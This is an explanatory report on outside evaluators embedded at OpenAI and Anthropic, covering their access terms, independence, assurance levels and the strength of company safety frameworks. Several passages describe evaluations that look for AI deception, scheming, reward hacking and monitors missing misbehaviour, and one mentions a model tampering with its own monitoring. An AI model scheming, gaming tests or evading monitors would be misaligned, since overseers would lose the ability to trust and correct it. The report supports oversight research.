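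An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that a monitor had been switched off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if the system's logs show it. If the logs are missing or outside the agreed scope, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the account. There is a reasonable case for checking such an account, since one employee may be mistaken, but it is a weakness that OpenAI does the checking.

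Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether misbehaviour would be detectable. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence that supports the conclusions, and Apollo can explain how much the redactions matter.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did in training and testing, as well as what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, so it can pursue unexpected findings there.

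OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October, which would have surveyed misalignment broadly. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have only preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, because they have not settled its scope.

**Transluce** will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). The review will focus more on these tests than on OpenAI's models.

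Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, a large number of transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

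Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the public cannot test those models. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

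**Goodfire** will use its tools for studying a model's internal workings (interpretability) to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, since Goodfire promises "deep access" without defining it. Thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The arrangement is closest to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, so it may make OpenAI's models safer without telling outsiders whether the models are safe enough.

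The table compares the five arrangements and shows whether each meets the September standard. Its entries on internal messages at OpenAI rely on Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale.

| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo Research | OpenAI: METR | OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI: Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | In place by 15 October 2026; no end date reported | Four months | None reported | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment intended for 2027 | None reported |
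| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the risk teams; architecture, customer data and privileged material excluded | Code, data, models and monitoring records relevant to agreed claims | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff interviews | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can ask for others | No terms reported | Researchers who can explain the tests | No terms reported |
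| Internal messages | No specific terms reported | No | No | No | No |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined beforehand; METR can challenge publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information; no detailed terms reported | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can explain the effect | Confidential information; no detailed terms reported |
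| Right to publish | Yes, without a veto | Two reports; limits on what employees say | Yes, after redaction | Yes, but only on released models | Yes, after redaction; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Against the pledge | Comes close, except on architecture | Falls short on staff and scope | Falls short on scope | Falls short, as Transluce acknowledges | Too vague to credit as employee-like |

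### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly welcome the assessments themselves but object to presenting them as what Altman had promised. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. She also objected that none of the assessors can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. An evaluator with access to Slack could find out which problems worried staff at the time, before anyone had written an official account.

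Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not hired to do a specific job. He also accused OpenAI of quietly withdrawing Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. He had asked colleagues why those conversations were necessary after Altman's public commitment.

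Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Even if Transluce found that a test was sound and METR found little misbehaviour in the training run, managers could still have ignored the test when they decided to release a model. Transluce's planned 2027 assessment may help, since it should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

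OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learned. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request a company statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

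The absence of standards explains why the four agreements differ from one another, but not why they fall short of Altman's own words. Anthropic had no standards to work from either, yet it had agreed to much broader terms a month earlier. Transluce had an incentive to present its agreement favourably, but it wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Judging by the terms in force in November, the critics are right that OpenAI had not met the pledge.

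They may still be wrong about where the programme is heading. OpenAI called it a first phase, and Apollo described its pilot as a first step towards broader rights. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, considered METR's task extremely narrow but thought these were reasonable collaborations if better-scoped ones followed. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but worries that the company did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

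Critics tend to overlook another advantage of a narrow task. Six people with four months have a fair chance of reaching an answer about a few specific claims, but if they have access to most of a company, they have to decide what to leave unread. OpenAI's approach may well produce better evidence on the questions it covers. However, it is worse at finding problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement, and finding those is the main reason for having evaluators inside the company.

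### Google, Meta and xAI

There is much less to report about the other large developers. Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, and xAI has provided METR with model access and free use for its research, according to METR's *Featured Research*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes that all three have also signed the White House Accord, which promises independent evaluation. This shows that the companies have worked with outside evaluators or promised to do so, but not that any has given evaluators a place inside the company.

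Google DeepMind and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Supporting a slowdown does not mean agreeing to host evaluators, and it is unclear whether any of the three has arranged embedded evaluation.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The first major result of METR's deeper access to Anthropic was an assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work began well before the new embedded programme and was separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to sensitive internal data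 and to employees, so the assessment is still the best example of what this kind of access can produce.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. The answer helps in estimating how much time developers have to prepare safeguards before models develop dangerous abilities.

Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers. The unreleased models were essential. Anthropic had completed the training runs of three more models between July and October, and their results made it untenable to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this, as Thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

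#### What METR concluded

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It considered this very uncertain and thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That range means Anthropic would make between nearly 16 months and three years of progress at the old rate each year.

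METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this figure is also very uncertain. If the pace had exactly doubled, simply dividing up the increase would give Anthropic 2 years of progress in a year with AI's help and about 1.2 years without it. People were still in charge of the research and mainly used the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

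Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to run.

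The main estimate could also be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving less at work that is hard to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

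These results came very close to the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on her colleagues' report, that Anthropic had already crossed it. The estimate alone is not enough to tell, because its interval includes values above and below two. Anthropic's policy also uses a stricter baseline, the fastest pace the company has seen without significant help from AI. If METR's comparison period was unusually slow, the increase over Anthropic's baseline would be smaller.

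#### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, thezvi reports, the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, especially since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data.

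McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as a trade-off. He wrote that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. The second reason is serious, but it would justify removing almost any detailed evidence of rapid progress, and redacting for that reason always protects Anthropic's lead as well. Readers cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

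Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The two figures agree reasonably well, but both depend on Anthropic's data.

For its review of the August risk report, published the same day as the report, METR compared the public and private versions with other internal data, which no outside reader could do. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who had carefully read everything Anthropic published would have underestimated the acceleration and had no reason to suspect the error.

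The October terms might have led to a fuller assessment, because they allow Anthropic to redact only narrow, predefined categories. How much difference this would make is uncertain, because news reports differ on what the terms restrict. UA.News lists the redaction categories as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, which would leave most evidence about the speed of research open to publication. CNA and Infobae describe the same three items as limits on what METR can see, and do not list the redaction categories. If the redaction categories also include details of training and computing power, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive, the embedded team could publish conclusions with much the same gaps.

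## What makes an outside reviewer independent

A reviewer can belong to a separate organisation and still depend on the developer for income, information or permission to speak. How far readers can trust its conclusions depends on who selects it, who pays it, what it can see, what it can publish, and whether the developer's staff can talk to it safely. A problem with just one of these can make a review unreliable. For example, a reviewer that takes no money from the developer may still reach wrong conclusions in good faith if it sees only the documents the developer chose.

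Evaluators set out minimum conditions in an open letter in September 2026. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. An earlier letter, announced in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called only for AI companies to give legal and technical protection to people who study their models in good faith.

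### Who selects the reviewer

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, or replace one that has been too critical. Even if it does neither, a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose the organisations that review them, and OpenAI must also approve the individuals whom Transluce sends.

OpenAI can screen those people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce. These are reasonable grounds, because someone working on site could steal valuable material or pass a training method to a rival. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company rejected someone for being a security risk or for being a known critic.

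*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. CNBC (2026) reports that Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations. A licence could establish that a reviewer is competent, but a company could still pick the most lenient licence holder. It would be safer for a public body to assign the reviewer and let the company object only on stated grounds.

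### Who pays

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, illustrate the danger of financial dependence with the collapse of Enron in the early 2000s. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. They add that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Assessors can also depend on a company by holding its shares or hoping to work there later. Shares are a particular problem in AI because some of the people best able to assess models come from the companies themselves and often cannot sell their shares for some time.

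Developers defend paying their reviewers on the grounds that somebody has to and there is no settled alternative. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. If developers paid into a common fund, none of them could withhold money from a reviewer it disliked. Brundage and colleagues also recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

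Some nonprofits decline payment for their reviews. METR took none from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. Reviewers that refuse fees need other backers. In August 2026, METR announced funding commitments of around $71 million over six months, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024.

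Staff may now be harder for METR to find than money. According to CNBC, it employs fewer than 50 people full time, so the six at Anthropic are more than 12% of them. A team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 people and leave fewer than 14 for everything else. Other evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. But its benchmarks measure how well models do industry-specific tasks, not the risk of a catastrophe.

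### What the reviewer can see

The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send prompts to a model and read its answers but cannot examine its weights or internal activity. A developer can grant more access and later withdraw it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if no one has told them, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

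Developers worry most about reviewers who also work with their rivals, because a person who has seen one company's training method will still know it when they work at the next. Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion: having the company's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both could weaken the review. An observer would learn what the team was investigating and might discourage staff from speaking frankly. If the ban covered whole organisations instead of individuals, METR could not have agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

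The fear of theft has some basis. Brundage and colleagues write that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen, though they do not blame reviewers. They suggest borrowing methods from other industries. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" can study a company's confidential documents without taking part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Software may eventually let a developer and an evaluator run a test while each keeps its own material private. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, PySyft, but only on small models not in commercial use.

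### What the reviewer can publish

A company can use a reviewer's private findings to improve its safeguards, but customers and governments cannot act on findings they don't know about. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October.

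Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that reviewers it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It also said that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get used to working together. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text, and that its standard practice lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Its summer pilot with METR and Redwood did not follow that practice.

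Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by publishing a redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then judge whether the redactions hid something important. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI follows this suggestion only in part, because the committee that will receive the full findings belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation.

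### Whether staff can speak safely

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor how models behave. They also warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

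The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He objected that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

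OpenAI published its account on 9 October, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes it at length. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. It did not specify what the three researchers had done. It said it remained committed to outside assessors, and it agreed that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models.

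The public evidence does not show who is right. Two of the researchers say that OpenAI brought up their contact with outsiders, so much of the disagreement is about whether that contact broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason for the dismissals. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, and it may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. But if employees do not know what their colleagues did wrong, their safest course is to say as little as possible to any reviewer. CNBC reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outside groups. The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to reviewers even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

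Written rules on what staff may tell a reviewer would protect both sides. OpenAI's list of employees approved to talk to Apollo Research protects the people on it but gives everyone else a reason to stay silent. The ban on retaliation that the open letter demands would also need someone outside the company to hear complaints, because otherwise the employer would decide whether it had retaliated.

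### Accenture, METR and Goodfire

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic fails several of these conditions. Anthropic selected and pays Accenture, and the two have a joint business group as part of a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This looks like the kind of commercial tie that the open letter opposes. Marc Warner, who runs Accenture's AI business Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

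Accenture's position clearly resembles Arthur Andersen's, since a harsh report could endanger much more than the evaluation fee. Accenture could still find faults that Anthropic then repairs, and a large firm can supply people whom a nonprofit may not have. If Accenture publicly criticised Anthropic, readers would have good reason to believe it, because the criticism would go against Accenture's commercial interest. A favourable report would deserve much less weight unless others could check the evidence.

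METR is more independent, but not fully. It took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and was also unpaid for its assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, and METR approved the final text. METR has also published serious criticism of Anthropic, which gave it access, including objections to the company's employee survey.

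However, the Hugging Face investigation showed how much METR relies on its host. According to Reuters, the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

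This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access affects what reviewers write, and METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing it. The worry comes from the developer's freedom to refuse the next investigation, so neither paying METR differently nor writing a better redaction clause would solve the problem. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove most of that worry.

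Apollo Research has a milder version of the same difficulty. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the pilot builds on earlier joint work with OpenAI, which tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend). That experience should help Apollo know where to look, but it also means that Apollo is assessing a company with which it has a research partnership to preserve.

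Goodfire raises a different problem, because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A company that helps correct a model's behaviour is poorly placed to certify that the correction worked, since it would be assessing its own work. thezvi also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain a separate company, but a reviewer whose owners might one day sell to the company under review has a large potential conflict of interest.

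### The AI Assurance Levels

A fully independent reviewer can still examine a company only superficially. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The levels do not measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could reach a high level of assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

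| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of one system, its chain of thought, and a small amount of internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals, plus safety cases, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, varied sources of income and disclosed terms |
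| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related internal communications | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

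The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence during three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, it would watch every major training run and could report that the company's computing records ruled out a large undisclosed one. AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government verifying a treaty.

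The paper gives several reasons why an accurate audit of one system can still mislead. A company might have a well-controlled public chatbot and a much riskier internal model with wider permissions. It might also loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so the conclusions no longer apply. An auditor at the higher levels therefore examines the whole company and monitors it for changes.

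Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce and could gain work from these recommendations, so others should also have a say in setting the standard.

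In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. Some later reviews have fallen short even of AAL-1. SecureBio, for example, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, far less than the few weeks AAL-1 typically requires.

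METR's work inside Anthropic now goes beyond AAL-1 and comes closest to AAL-2. METR's assessment of research speed drew on 11 weeks of internal access. But an AAL-2 audit would also repeat a sample of the company's safety tests, verify that the models under review are the ones in use, and interview staff in areas such as security and policy. The auditor would also have to be accredited, and the paper lists an accreditation programme among the things the field still has to create.

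Apollo Research's pilot has some of the depth of AAL-2 but covers only four agreed claims. Neither company's arrangements reach AAL-3. Anthropic excludes the architecture of its models, and OpenAI's assessors cannot read internal Slack messages.

### Bank examiners and other inspectors

Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners holds in one respect, because a reviewer who is present every day can notice routine failures that never appear in a report. But bank examiners work for a public supervisor, and a bank cannot turn them away or negotiate which departments they visit. The supervisor can also order the bank to correct a problem, whereas METR can only report what it finds or leave.

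Bank supervisors usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential, which is easier to accept because they can act on the findings themselves. METR has no such power, so it needs stronger publication rights than a bank examiner does. Industry money need not compromise a reviewer. Many bank supervisors charge banks fees, but a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings cannot refuse to pay.

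Financial auditors are closer to today's AI evaluators, because the companies they examine pay them. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke a reviewer's accreditation. Such a body could punish a reviewer for hiding a conflict of interest or ignoring evidence, but judging whether the reviewer had reached the right answer would be harder. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against invoices and bank statements under established rules, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a model is safe.

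Koivula and Tlaie prefer the example of TÜV, the German technical inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This is a possible model for pooled funding, since the inspector belonged to no single owner. But a qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the brewery's boiler, and AI evaluators have no test that dependable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results reveal much about a model outside the test's specific settings.

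## How far the frameworks bind the companies

An outside reviewer's finding that a company has broken a promise matters more if the promise had a definite meaning and someone can enforce it. The promises in the frameworks vary widely in strength, often within the same document. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and only a few recent laws restrict how a company treats its own framework.

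### Kinds of commitment

A statement of intent describes what a company hopes or plans to do. A conditional promise applies only if something else happens first, while an unconditional promise applies whatever happens. A legal duty differs from all of these because a government can punish a breach.

| Kind | A real clause | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Anthropic "will work toward a practice" of comprehensive public review | Very little, as long as Anthropic can point to some effort |
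| Conditional promise | If a model has High capability, OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it | Deploying the model without such safeguards, though OpenAI judges both the capability and the safeguards |
| Unconditional promise | Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Six months without a report |
| Legal duty | Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it | A breach that the state can prove, with a penalty of up to $1 million |

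The promises that matter most for safety are conditional, and the company usually decides whether the condition holds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. The researchers accept that vague wording may be sensible while the science is uncertain. But it prevents outsiders from predicting what the company will do, or telling afterwards whether it kept its promise.

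It is often unclear who could stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders cannot tell which body within Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The index's strongest criticism is of xAI. It found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which makes xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

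Unconditional promises are easier to check, but they tend to be about publication and procedure. Anthropic, for example, could publish every risk report on time and still misjudge the risk.

### The power to revise

Even an unconditional promise binds a company only until it changes its framework. Anthropic rewrote its automated research threshold twice in 2026 before disclosing in November that it had met the threshold. Outsiders have to compare the versions and guess whether Anthropic would have met it sooner under the earlier wording.

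Companies need to revise these documents as they learn, and some changes strengthened Anthropic's policy, such as giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review. However, Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that unless a company lists and explains its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a weakened commitment.

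SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets the public see when a developer weakens its commitments, but does not prevent the developer from doing so.

### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards because a rival's are worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had such provisions in October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The provisions rely on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to some baseline. All six companies, explicitly or by implication, use their competitors' models as one baseline.

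OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. It promises to do this only if the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

The other clauses are looser. Google DeepMind may adjust its security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers what its model adds to the open-weight models already available, and Amazon asks whether its model gives more help than existing tools. Meta's requirement that a model "uniquely" enable a threat has a similar effect.

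A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a company that blocks dangerous questions inconveniences its legitimate users, and may protect almost nobody if anyone can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. Safeguards also take time and money, although no framework gives this as a reason.

To use the argument honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is equally capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that called for them. A company that cannot settle this about its own model is unlikely to settle it about a rival's. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret, and their public claims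 may exaggerate what their models can do.

Total risk may also rise even if the comparison is accurate. Some harms, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide, grow with the number of users, so a second poorly protected chatbot harms people who never used the first. An attacker could also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither model could do alone.

Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose a company accepts 10% more risk than its rival because the difference seems small, and the next company does the same. After five such steps, the risk is 61% higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would keep it from becoming the least protective, but its standard would still depend on the least careful company with a comparable model. One careless release could also trigger the clauses of several companies at once.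 Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened its position on competitors in stages. Its first policy included a promise to pause training, which it could relax only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and press for regulation in the United States.

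Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that stopped would also be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. METR's 2023 escape clause addressed a similar problem. METR wanted a developer in this position to warn the authorities, whereas Anthropic's current policy calls for the approval of its board and the Trust.

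The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not persuaded and urged Anthropic to restore the pledge. They described a "moving goalpost" across the industry. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

The critics have a strong case because a pledge to pause is needed most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close behind. A pledge that applies only to a company with a significant lead will probably not apply then. Anthropic's argument fits a long pause better than a short one. A company that stopped for two years could lose its influence over how others build AI, but one that stopped for a few weeks to repair a faulty safeguard probably would not.

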